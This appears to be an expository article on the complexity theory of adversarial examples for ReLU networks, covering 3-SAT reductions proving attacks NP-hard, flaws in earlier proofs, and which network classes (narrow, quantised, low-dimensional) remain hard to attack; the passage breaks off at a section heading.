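# NP-hardness of attacking ReLU networks, and defences that rely on it

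## Adversarial examples, ReLU networks and NP-hardness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives it a different label. For example, a network can label a photograph of a traffic sign as a different sign after a change that a driver wouldn't see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, traces the modern study of such inputs to the observation that very small changes can alter a network's predictions. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have routinely broken them.

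Some of this work studies mathematically how much computation an attack must take. For ReLU networks, a large and common class, finding the smallest change to an input that alters its label is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network and every input. Some defences try to use this difficulty as protection. Yet fast, approximate attacks still succeed against ordinary networks, which raises the question of why the NP-hardness result offers so little protection.

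### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Units in the output layer often have no activation function. A classifier typically has one output for each label and picks the label with the largest output.

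Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of x₁ and x₂. At the input (3, 1), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) are on, meaning they receive a positive number, while ReLU(−x₂) is off. The output is therefore (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. At (1, 3), only ReLU(x₂) is on, and the output is x₂.

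An input's activation pattern is the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off at that input. Within a region of inputs that share a pattern, the network is a linear function, and standard optimisation methods quickly find the nearest point with a different label. The difficulty is the number of regions. Three ReLUs allow at most 2³ = 8 patterns, and k ReLUs allow at most 2ᵏ. Many patterns never occur (ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) cannot both be on), but the upper limit for a network with 1,000 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, is still about 10³⁰¹.

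### Measuring a small change

The size of a change to an input is measured by a distance. The L1 distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute changes to their coordinates, the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. A limit on L∞ therefore permits a small change to every pixel of an image at once, and these changes can add up. For example, if an output depends on 1,000 coordinates with a weight of 0.01 each, adding 0.1 to all of them raises the output by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a similar explanation of adversarial examples, in which a model that relies on many weak features is vulnerable to a change that pushes all of them in the harmful direction together.

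Given a distance measure and a radius ε, an adversarial example for an input x is an input x′ within distance ε of x that the classifier labels differently from x. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a label chosen in advance. The radius is a proxy for changes too small to matter to a person. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) acknowledge that this simplifies human perception. For scale, if the pixel values of an 8-bit image run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255.

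The minimal perturbation, written d\*(x), is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. For example, a toy classifier that answers A when ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is positive and B otherwise labels the input (3, 1) A. The nearest B inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The minimal perturbation is 1 in L∞, because moving both coordinates by 1 gives (2, 2). It is √2, about 1.41, in L2 and 2 in L1. An adversarial example within radius ε = 1.2 therefore exists in L∞ but not in L2 or L1, so a claim of robustness must specify both the distance and the radius. For a given distance and radius, the network is robust at x exactly when d\*(x) is greater than ε.

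### Finding one, finding the nearest, proving there are none

Papers on this subject use the word "attack" for more than one job, and the jobs differ a good deal in what they demand.

A search for an adversarial example within ε can stop as soon as it finds one. Anyone can check the result by measuring the distance and running the network once. Heuristic attacks search quickly, usually by using gradients to repeatedly move the input in the direction that most favours a wrong label. A failed attack does not prove that there is no adversarial example within ε, since there may be one in a region the attack did not search.

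To prove that no adversarial example exists within ε of x, one must rule out every point in that region. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no adversarial example exists there or returns one.

To find the nearest adversarial example, an algorithm has to produce an x′ at distance d\*(x) and show that no adversarial example is closer. An exact attack is one that always does this or proves that no adversarial example exists within ε.

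*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verifiers. A typical problem consists of a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a radius ε and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving that no counterexample exists or for correctly finding one, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, because the organisers can check its counterexample by running it through the network, whereas they have no equally simple way to check a claim that none exists.

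A real attacker only needs to find some adversarial example within ε. An example at 0.9ε does the same damage as one at 0.5ε, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the nearest one, and has no use for a proof that none exists. The attack also doesn't have to work on every input. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attacker can concentrate on one input at a time, while a defender has to guarantee robustness over a large part of the input space. For example, someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter can try a hundred images and needs only one to get through. The people who need exact distances and proofs are mostly researchers who measure robustness and engineers who have to certify a system.

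### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the required computation grows with the size of the input. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* defines the class P as the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of n objects, the time grows no faster than nᵏ for some constant k. Running a ReLU network on an input is in P, since the computer uses each weight once.

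NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there an adversarial example within ε?" is in NP because a proposed x′ is quick to check, provided it can be written down compactly. The coordinates of x′ are real numbers, and writing them out might take very many digits. Marro and Lombardi avoid this problem by assuming that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files and floating-point numbers do. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses a different certificate, the activation pattern of x′ together with the output that beats the correct one. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the question becomes a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any point satisfies them. This argument covers L1 and L∞, where "within ε of x" is also a set of linear inequalities, but not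 L2, where the region is round.

The class coNP contains the problems that have short, checkable proofs when the answer is no. "Is the network robust at x within ε?" is such a problem, because a single adversarial example proves that the answer is no. As far as anyone knows, there is no short proof in general when the answer is yes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify answers to this kind of question.

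Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some condition holds?" Training a robust network is a natural example. It means finding weights such that every change to x within ε leaves the label the same, so the search includes proving that no adversarial example exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. Their defence, Counter-Attack, attacks each input it receives, so an attacker must find an adversarial example that has no adversarial examples of its own nearby. That problem has the same form. Most theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP. If they are right, even a machine that answered every NP question instantly could not solve all of Σ₂ᵖ in polynomial time.

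Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies questions about ReLU networks by how they quantify over the network's inputs. A question with one "there exists" is in NP, a question with one "for all" is in coNP, and a question with a "there exists" followed by a "for all" is in Σ₂ᵖ.

### What an NP-hardness theorem means

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using polynomial-time reductions, which quickly translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

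Proofs that attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard usually start from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d), in which each bracket joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. The proof translates any such formula into a network, an input and a radius, so that an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and through 3-SAT every other problem in NP. The translation has to go from formulas to networks, because translating attacks into formulas would show only that attacks are no harder than 3-SAT.

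Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε of an input x is NP-complete, in L∞ and in the other usual distances. This extends a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues on linear properties of ReLU networks. Finding the nearest adversarial example is at least as hard, because comparing its distance d\*(x) with ε shows whether one exists within ε. Proving that none exists within ε is coNP-complete.

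Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out any algorithm that works for every ReLU network, input and ε, always answers correctly, and always finishes in polynomial time. It does not cover algorithms for a particular network, or algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally. Quanta Magazine still described the question of whether P = NP as open on 3 December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post published the same day on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow holds firmly that P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime.

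### The defender's hope

Encryption protects people online by relying on computations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product is hard as far as anyone knows. ReLU networks seem to offer a similar difference in difficulty, because running one takes little computation, while attacking it is NP-hard. A defender could use this difference if checking an input stayed easy and fooling the check were hard, but the NP-hardness theorem falls short of guaranteeing that in four ways.

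NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but an attacker faces typical cases. The theorem can hold even if the networks that are hard to attack are rare and contrived, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely such networks are to arise naturally. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means that instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as randomly generated keys, are hard. Worst-case and average-case difficulty can differ greatly. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely encounter an instance of satisfiability, the family of problems that includes 3-SAT, that they can't solve, unless they go looking for one. Whether trained networks are also usually easy to attack is a separate question.

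The theorem also concerns exact answers, while an attacker can use approximate ones. Approximation with a guarantee is still hard in theory. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify an L1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true minimal perturbation, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is roughly 9, so even a very loose guarantee is intractable in the worst case. The result does not rule out heuristic attacks, because they give no guarantee.

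A third gap is that complexity classes describe what happens as problems grow without limit, whereas a deployed network has one size. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential and one that takes n⁶ steps is polynomial, yet at n = 1,000 the exponential algorithm takes about a thousand steps and the polynomial one takes 10¹⁸. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only when n reaches about 7,750. A similar case arose in October 2026, when an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow 3-SAT has to be. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the established technique for solving such formulas in practice.

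In encryption, the key holder does the easy computation and the intruder faces the hard one. A defence that has to solve a hard problem for each input partly reverses this, because the defender must do the hard computation on every input, including those from honest users. The attacker needs to compute only for the few inputs worth attacking, and can do so in advance.

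## Proving that an attack on a ReLU network is NP-hard

The reduction from 3-SAT needs a network whose label an attacker can change exactly when the formula has a solution. A ReLU network can easily evaluate a formula when all its inputs are 0 or 1. But the network also accepts every number in between, and an input that sets a variable to 0.5, for example, might change the label even though the formula has no solution. Wurm's 2026 paper on security properties gives a short construction that rules this out.

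### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The brackets of a 3-SAT formula are called clauses, and the three variables or negated variables in each are its literals. Wurm's network has one input x for each variable X, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. In the first layer, two ReLUs compute a value for the literal X, and two more compute a value for its negation:

value of X = 2 ReLU(x − ½) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

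value of not X = 2 ReLU(½ − x) − 2 ReLU(−x)

The value of X is 0 for every x up to ½, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. The value of not X is 1 for every x up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = ½, and stays at 0 after that. At most one of the two is above 0 at any input, so a literal and its negation can't both be even partly true. Both are 0 at x = ½.

The next layer has two ReLUs for each clause. If s is the sum of the clause's three literal values, the clause value is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which equals s up to 1 and then stays at 1. A clause with three true literals therefore counts only once. The output, M, is the sum of the clause values. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + 2m + 1 units, so 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses give a network of 12,001 units. A computer can write out the network in time proportional to the length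 of the formula.

The proof relies on two properties of M. The first is that when every input is 0 or 1, M equals the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, because each literal value is 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false.

At any other input, M is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each coordinate above ½ to 1 and every other coordinate to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals are false. A literal X is false after rounding only if x was at most ½, and a literal not X only if x was above ½. In both cases the literal's value is 0, so the clause adds nothing to M. Each of the other clauses adds at most 1.

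For the formula (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃), the table gives the clause values and the output at five inputs.

| Input | First clause | Second clause | Output M | Clauses satisfied after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |

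At (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), for example, X₁ and not X₂ each have the value 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the other literals are 0. Each clause contains one of these two literals, so M is 0.8. The input rounds to (1, 0, 0), which satisfies both clauses.

### From the network to an attack

Wurm built this network to study backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a network to give a chosen label. For that purpose, Wurm added a second output that always equals m − ½, making the network a classifier that answers "yes" if M is at least m − ½ and "no" otherwise.

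The same classifier gives an attack problem if the attack starts at x = (½, …, ½) with an L∞ radius of ½. Marro and Lombardi use the same starting point and radius in their proof. M is 0 at x, so the label there is "no". The inputs within distance ½ of x are those with every coordinate between 0 and 1. It remains to show that at least one of these inputs has the label "yes" exactly when the formula has a solution.

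If the formula has a solution, writing it as 0s and 1s gives an input at distance exactly ½ from x. This input satisfies all m clauses, so M = m, its label is "yes", and it is an adversarial example.

Now suppose an adversarial example x′ exists. M is at least m − ½ at x′, so rounding x′ gives an assignment that satisfies at least m − ½ clauses. The number of satisfied clauses is an integer no greater than m, so it is m, and the rounded x′ satisfies the formula.

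This proves that attacks are NP-hard. An algorithm that found the adversarial example would even supply the formula's solution, by rounding.

In the worked example, m − ½ is 1.5. The input (1, 0, 0) is an adversarial example at distance 0.5, and (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) is one at distance 0.2, which rounds to the solution (1, 0, 1). The input (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) also rounds to a solution but is not an adversarial example. This does not affect the proof, which needs only that every input that changes the label rounds to a solution.

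The formula made of all eight possible clauses on three variables has no solution, because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. M is therefore never more than 7, and since the label changes only at 7.5, the network is robust at x for any radius. In general, the largest value of M is m if the formula has a solution and at most m − 1 if it doesn't, which leaves a margin of ½ on either side of the threshold.

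The rounding argument holds at any distance from x, so the proof also works for L1 and L2 with a larger radius. A radius of n/2 is enough to reach every input of 0s and 1s in L1, L2 and L∞. There are only two labels, so only one is wrong, and the proof covers both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Why attacking is in NP and certifying is in coNP

To be NP-complete, the attack problem must also be in NP. The usual certificate is the activation pattern of an adversarial example, which a checker turns into a linear program.

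The checker adds conditions for each ReLU according to the pattern. If the ReLU is on, its input must be at least 0 and its output must equal its input. If it is off, its input must be at most 0 and its output must be 0. The L∞ limit adds two inequalities for each coordinate, and the requirement that the wrong label score higher adds one more. Bollig writes each ReLU as an "or" between the two cases, which turns a whole network into a logical formula about real numbers. An activation pattern selects one case for each ReLU, so only linear conditions remain.

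In the worked example, the pattern at (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) has 5 of the 16 hidden ReLUs on. Within that pattern the output is

M = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃ − 2,

and a linear program can find the smallest radius at which M reaches 1.5. Moving x₁ and x₃ up by r and x₂ down by r gives M = 8r, so the radius is 1.5/8 = 0.1875. No other pattern does better. Within distance r of the centre, a literal value is at most 2r. X₁ and X₂ can each help only one clause at a time, while X₃ can help both, so M is never more than 2r + 2r + 4r. The minimal perturbation d\*(x) is therefore 0.1875. This small case was easy to settle by hand, but 16 ReLUs allow up to 65,536 patterns, and in general nobody knows a fast way to find the right one.

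Linear programs do not directly allow strict inequalities such as "greater than", which are needed if a tie counts as the original label. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, deal with this by adding variables that measure the slack in the strict conditions, optimising over them, and checking their signs. They also use the standard fact that a linear program with rational coefficients and an optimal solution has an optimal solution of polynomial length. So if a network with rational weights has any adversarial example in L1 or L∞, it has one of polynomial length, and x′ itself can serve as the certificate.

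According to Wurm, verification researchers have repeatedly proved versions of this result for a decade, although it is a special case of a theorem Sontag published in 1985 about formulas that add and compare real numbers. The theorem applies because the unknowns are the network's inputs. If the weights were unknown too, the network would multiply unknowns together and the conditions would no longer be linear.

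Certifying robustness means showing that no attack exists. In the reduction, the network is robust at x exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has no solution is coNP-complete. If every robust network had a short, checkable proof of its robustness, every formula without a solution would also have a short, checkable proof that it has none, and NP would equal coNP, which most theorists do not believe.

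The same difficulty arises in questions other than robustness. Wurm applies one more ReLU to the output, giving ReLU(M − (m − 1)), which is 0 at every input exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding whether a ReLU network always outputs the same number is therefore coNP-complete too. In the 2024 paper, Wurm had already placed several related questions in the same class, including whether two networks compute the same function.

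### Where the theorem comes from

The first of these reductions appeared in *Reluplex* by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who wanted to verify 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for an aircraft collision avoidance system. A typical property was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" stays below a set value. They defined a property as a list of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and claimed that deciding whether some input satisfies such a list is NP-complete. Their proof of hardness also translates a 3-SAT formula into a network. To show membership in NP, they proposed guessing the input and running the network on it.

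Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, saw no reason to doubt the claim but found flaws in both halves of the proof. The translation allowed inputs other than 0 and 1. The membership argument did not limit the number of digits in the guessed input, but an NP certificate must have polynomial length. They repaired the translation and replaced the guessed input with a guessed activation pattern. Katz and colleagues later published an extended version of their paper, which corrected the translation slightly differently but, as Sälzer and Lange point out, still had the gap in the membership argument.

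Sälzer and Lange also showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. With inputs between 0 and 1, their network computes

y = Σ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − s),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Here s again adds up the values of a clause's three literals, but the value of X is simply x and the value of not X is 1 − x. Each variable contributes its distance from ½ to the first sum, so that sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Any clause that is then false subtracts 1. The output therefore equals n/2 exactly when the inputs are a solution of the formula. In the worked example, y is 1.5 at (1, 0, 0), which is n/2, and only 0.4 at (0.7, 0.3, 0.5).

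Both networks prevent attackers from gaining by using inputs between 0 and 1. Wurm's network ensures that rounding an input keeps every satisfied clause satisfied, while Sälzer and Lange's gives a higher output when inputs are further from ½. The network with one hidden layer is simpler, but it has no margin, because y falls below n/2 if any input deviates even slightly from 0 or 1. Later work, including *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), extends hardness for a single hidden layer to other sets of inputs.

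Neither Katz and colleagues nor Sälzer and Lange set out to prove a theorem about adversarial examples, but other researchers cited Katz and colleagues' 2017 result as one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), for example, credits them with showing that verifying robustness is NP-complete. That paper's own theorem is about adversarial examples, and shows that even a rough approximation is hard, but only in the L1 norm.

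The general theorem for attacks is Marro and Lombardi's Theorem 3.1. It covers untargeted L∞ attacks, and corollaries extend it to targeted attacks and to the other Lᵖ distances. Their classifier is a logical circuit made of ReLUs. It treats each input above ½ as true and any other as false, evaluates the formula gate by gate, and gives label 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise.

A circuit needs a sharp switch from 0 to 1, which no ReLU network can compute on the real numbers because its output is continuous. Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits, which avoids this problem because two different inputs are then always at least some distance μ apart. The function (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ μ, and no input falls between 0 and μ.

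The starting point (½, …, ½) counts as all false, so it would get label 1 whenever the all-false assignment solved the formula. Marro and Lombardi therefore add gates that detect this input and give it label 0. Any other input has label 1 exactly when it encodes a solution, which makes the rest of the proof short. For distances such as L2, where the corners of the cube lie outside the radius, they move each coordinate only slightly above or below ½, which is enough to set its truth value.

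The printed proof has a small error in the "or" gate, which outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0. Using the paper's other step function, which is 0 at 0, fixes the gate, and the theorem still holds.

Under the same assumption, x′ itself is a certificate for membership in NP, whether or not the classifier uses ReLUs. Marro and Lombardi conclude that attacking is NP-complete for the class of all polynomial-time classifiers, and they use a similar construction to prove their stronger result about training robust networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends hardness to networks with random noise in their weights.

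### Common mistakes in these proofs

The most common mistake is to check a construction only on inputs of 0 and 1. In the original proof by Katz and colleagues, the value of not X is 1 − x, and a clause has the value 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 whenever s is at least 1. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, the network also computes

ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ)

for a very small number δ, and the specification requires this to be between 0 and δ. But as Sälzer and Lange noticed, it is between 0 and δ for every x from 0 to 1. At x = 2δ, for example, it is simply 0. The constraint therefore excludes nothing.

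The proof fails on the formula with all eight clauses on three variables, which has no solution. At (½, ½, ½), every literal has the value ½, so s is 1.5 in every clause and every clause counts as true. The input therefore meets the whole specification. Sälzer and Lange's replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be 0 restores the proof.

A construction that works for one problem can also fail for another. Wurm's network guarantees that an input between 0 and 1 never satisfies more than its rounded version, which is enough when the attacker wants M to be high. In the backdoor problem, whoever chooses the trigger wants M to stay low. Setting a variable to ½ makes both X and not X false, which is impossible with true and false values. Even the formula (X or not X or X), which is always true, then gives M = 0. Wurm's proof for backdoors therefore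 covers only triggers from a finite list of values, and it is an open question whether the problem is equally hard for arbitrary real-valued triggers.

Another mistake is to prove hardness for a specification that no attacker faces. The specification of Katz and colleagues requires several outputs to lie in given ranges at once, including one for each variable. An attacker only has to make one output overtake another. Hardness of the general problem does not imply hardness of this special case, which could have been easier. A proof about attacks has to combine all the conditions into a single comparison between labels, as Wurm does with the threshold m − ½.

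An attack also starts from a given input, whose label must not depend on whether the formula has a solution. Starting the attack on Wurm's network at (0, …, 0) would invalidate the proof, because if the all-false assignment solved the formula, that input would already be labelled "yes" and the attacker would be searching for a "no".

Allowing inputs with unlimited digits undermines a proof of membership in NP, as it did for Katz and colleagues, but a proof of hardness may also depend on limited precision. If inputs can be any real numbers, Marro and Lombardi's step function takes fractional values for inputs between 0 and μ. The gates then receive numbers that are neither true nor false, so the argument fails. Fine-grained inputs also make the step extremely steep. Two 32-bit floating-point numbers can be as close as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the slope, 1/μ, is about 7 × 10⁴⁴, which is larger than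 any finite number the 32-bit format can hold. The theorem remains valid because it assumes that the network computes exactly, but this network can't run in 32-bit arithmetic.

Wurm's network avoids the problem because none of its weights is larger than 2 and its threshold has a margin. It also works on 8-bit images, even though their pixels cannot equal ½ exactly. If every pixel starts at 127/255, each negated literal equals 1/255 and M is at most 3m/255, far below m − ½. A radius of 128/255 lets each pixel reach both 0 and 1, and the rounding argument is unchanged.

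This still assumes that the network itself computes without rounding errors. Wurm cites Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who studied networks that run in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic. They found that verification is PSPACE-complete when specifications are written in terms of individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe it is larger than NP.

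## Finding which networks and attacks the hardness proofs cover

The networks in the 3-SAT proofs have one input for every variable of a formula and compute with exact numbers. A real network may have few inputs, narrow layers or 8-bit weights, and a theorem about ReLU networks in general does not establish whether networks with these restrictions are easier to attack. If a class of networks is hard to attack, so is any class that contains it. A fast attack that works on a whole class also works on every smaller class within it. The table gives the main cases for deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε in L∞.

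| Class of ReLU networks | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Many inputs, one hidden layer | NP-complete |
| Many inputs, low-precision arithmetic | NP-complete |
| One real-valued input, four units per layer, any depth | NP-complete |
| One real-valued input, two or three units per layer, any depth | Open |
| One unit per layer, any depth | Polynomial time |
| Fixed number of inputs and layers | Polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both |
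| Fixed number of inputs, each with a fixed number of bits | Polynomial time |
| Fixed number of ReLUs | Polynomial time |

### Narrow networks

Proofs that use at least one unit per variable cannot show whether networks with very narrow layers are hard to attack. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved that four units per layer are enough for NP-completeness, even with a single input between 0 and 1.

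The reduction encodes a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so (true, false, true) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so the network can change its answer gradually in the gap. Binary digits would leave no gap, and a network reading the first digit would have to jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, which a ReLU network cannot do because it is continuous. The network reads one digit at a time, layer after layer, while keeping track of the clauses, so the proof uses depth where other proofs use width.

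Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and an attacker could exploit them, like the input 0.5 in the flawed proof by Katz and colleagues. To prevent this, Bournez and colleagues add a two-unit-wide subnetwork, repeated n times for n variables. Its output is 0 only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. One of the four units in each layer carries this error signal to the end of the network, where it penalises the input.

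The theorem is about deciding whether some input between 0 and 1 makes the output meet a condition, such as reaching a threshold. To turn this into an attack problem, the reduction sets the starting point to x = ½ and the radius to ½, then runs the network at x. If the output meets the condition, the formula has a solution, and the reduction can return some network that has an adversarial example. Otherwise x has the label "no", and an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

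A network with one unit per layer is easy to attack. The first unit combines all the inputs into one number, and the later units can only stretch, shift, flip or clip it. The resulting function never changes direction and has few pieces, so an algorithm can check each one. The cases of two and three units per layer are open, although Bournez and colleagues proved hardness at three for an attacker who may use only valid codes.

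*Iterated Narrow Networks* reaches the same result for four units per layer by simulating a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. It also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, with six units per layer. Exact questions about tanh involve exponentials, and there may be no algorithm that can always answer them. The theorem therefore allows a tolerance δ, so an algorithm only has to distinguish networks whose output can come within δ of a target region from those whose output always stays more than 2δ away.

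The same paper considers a network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, a simplified model of a controller that acts many times in a row. Deciding whether the network reaches a bad state is NP-complete if the number of steps is at most the length of the problem's description. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it.

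These results show that narrow layers alone do not make attacks easy, but the hard networks with one input need that input to be extremely precise. With 100 variables, two valid codes can differ by only 2 × 4⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. If the single input were a 32-bit number, an attacker could try all 4.3 billion values. At ordinary precision, attacks can therefore be hard only on networks with many inputs.

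### Low-precision arithmetic

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store and process numbers with only a few bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) that verification is still NP-complete when the weights and the computation use the same finite-precision arithmetic. Their result covers specifications made of linear constraints, which include ordinary L∞ attacks.

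As in Marro and Lombardi's proof, x′ is the certificate for membership in NP, and the checker runs the network with the same rounding as the deployed network. Rounding does not remove the hardness, which is unsurprising because restricting a problem to discrete values often makes it harder. For example, linear programming takes polynomial time, but its decision version becomes NP-complete when some variables must be integers.

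The PSPACE result that Wurm cites applies to a different setting, where the network has exact weights, the arithmetic is a separate part of the problem, and the specification can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues say that readers have often misunderstood the 2021 paper that first proved PSPACE-hardness, and they attribute the extra difficulty to the richer specifications rather than to quantisation. Someone attacking an 8-bit image classifier within an L∞ radius faces the NP-complete problem.

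### Few inputs

A network with few inputs has far fewer linear regions than its ReLUs have possible activation patterns. If it has two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, while 100 ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. An exact attack can list the regions and solve one linear program for each.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For n = 100 and ℓ = 2, this is 10⁴ when d = 2, and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ when d = 784, the number of pixels in a standard small image of a handwritten digit. The second figure is far too high, because 100 ReLUs have at most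 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which is still too many to search one by one.

Depth also raises the exponent. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have only five inputs, but their 300 ReLUs form six hidden layers of 50, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

The relevant dimension is the number of quantities the attacker can vary, which may be smaller than the number of network inputs. Suppose an attacker can change only the brightness and contrast of an image, by multiplying every pixel by one number and adding another. The attack then has two dimensions, however many pixels there are. If the network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, the attacker has to check at most 500,501 regions. If the attacker can instead change every pixel of a 784-pixel image independently, the attack has 784 dimensions, even if natural images of digits vary in far fewer ways.

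A better algorithm might in principle avoid raising n to a power that grows with d, as algorithms for some related problems do. For example, one algorithm checks whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, and its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a fixed power of n. At d = 10, the first factor is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for a network of any size, whereas nᵈ is 10³⁰ at n = 1,000.

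Froese and colleagues proved that attacking a ReLU network is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. There is therefore probably no attack algorithm that takes f(d) × Nᶜ steps, where N is the length of the network's description and c is the same for every d. Such an algorithm would give an equally good one for finding a clique of size k, which is a set of k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other, and most theorists think no such clique algorithm exists. The proof turns the search for a clique of size k into a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. A reduction that adds an input for every variable of a formula would show nothing about small d.

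Their theorem asks whether a network's output is positive anywhere, while an attack starts from a given input and has a limited radius. A geometric version of the theorem closes this gap. It concerns networks with one hidden layer and no biases, of the form

f(x) = Σ ReLU(aᵢ · x) − Σ ReLU(bⱼ · x).

Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies f(x) by the same number, so if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to x = 0. An attack that starts at 0, where f is 0 and the label is "no", can therefore succeed exactly when f is positive somewhere, for every radius and every distance measure. This makes the attack problem W[1]-hard in d too, even for one hidden layer.

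### Cases with fast exact attacks

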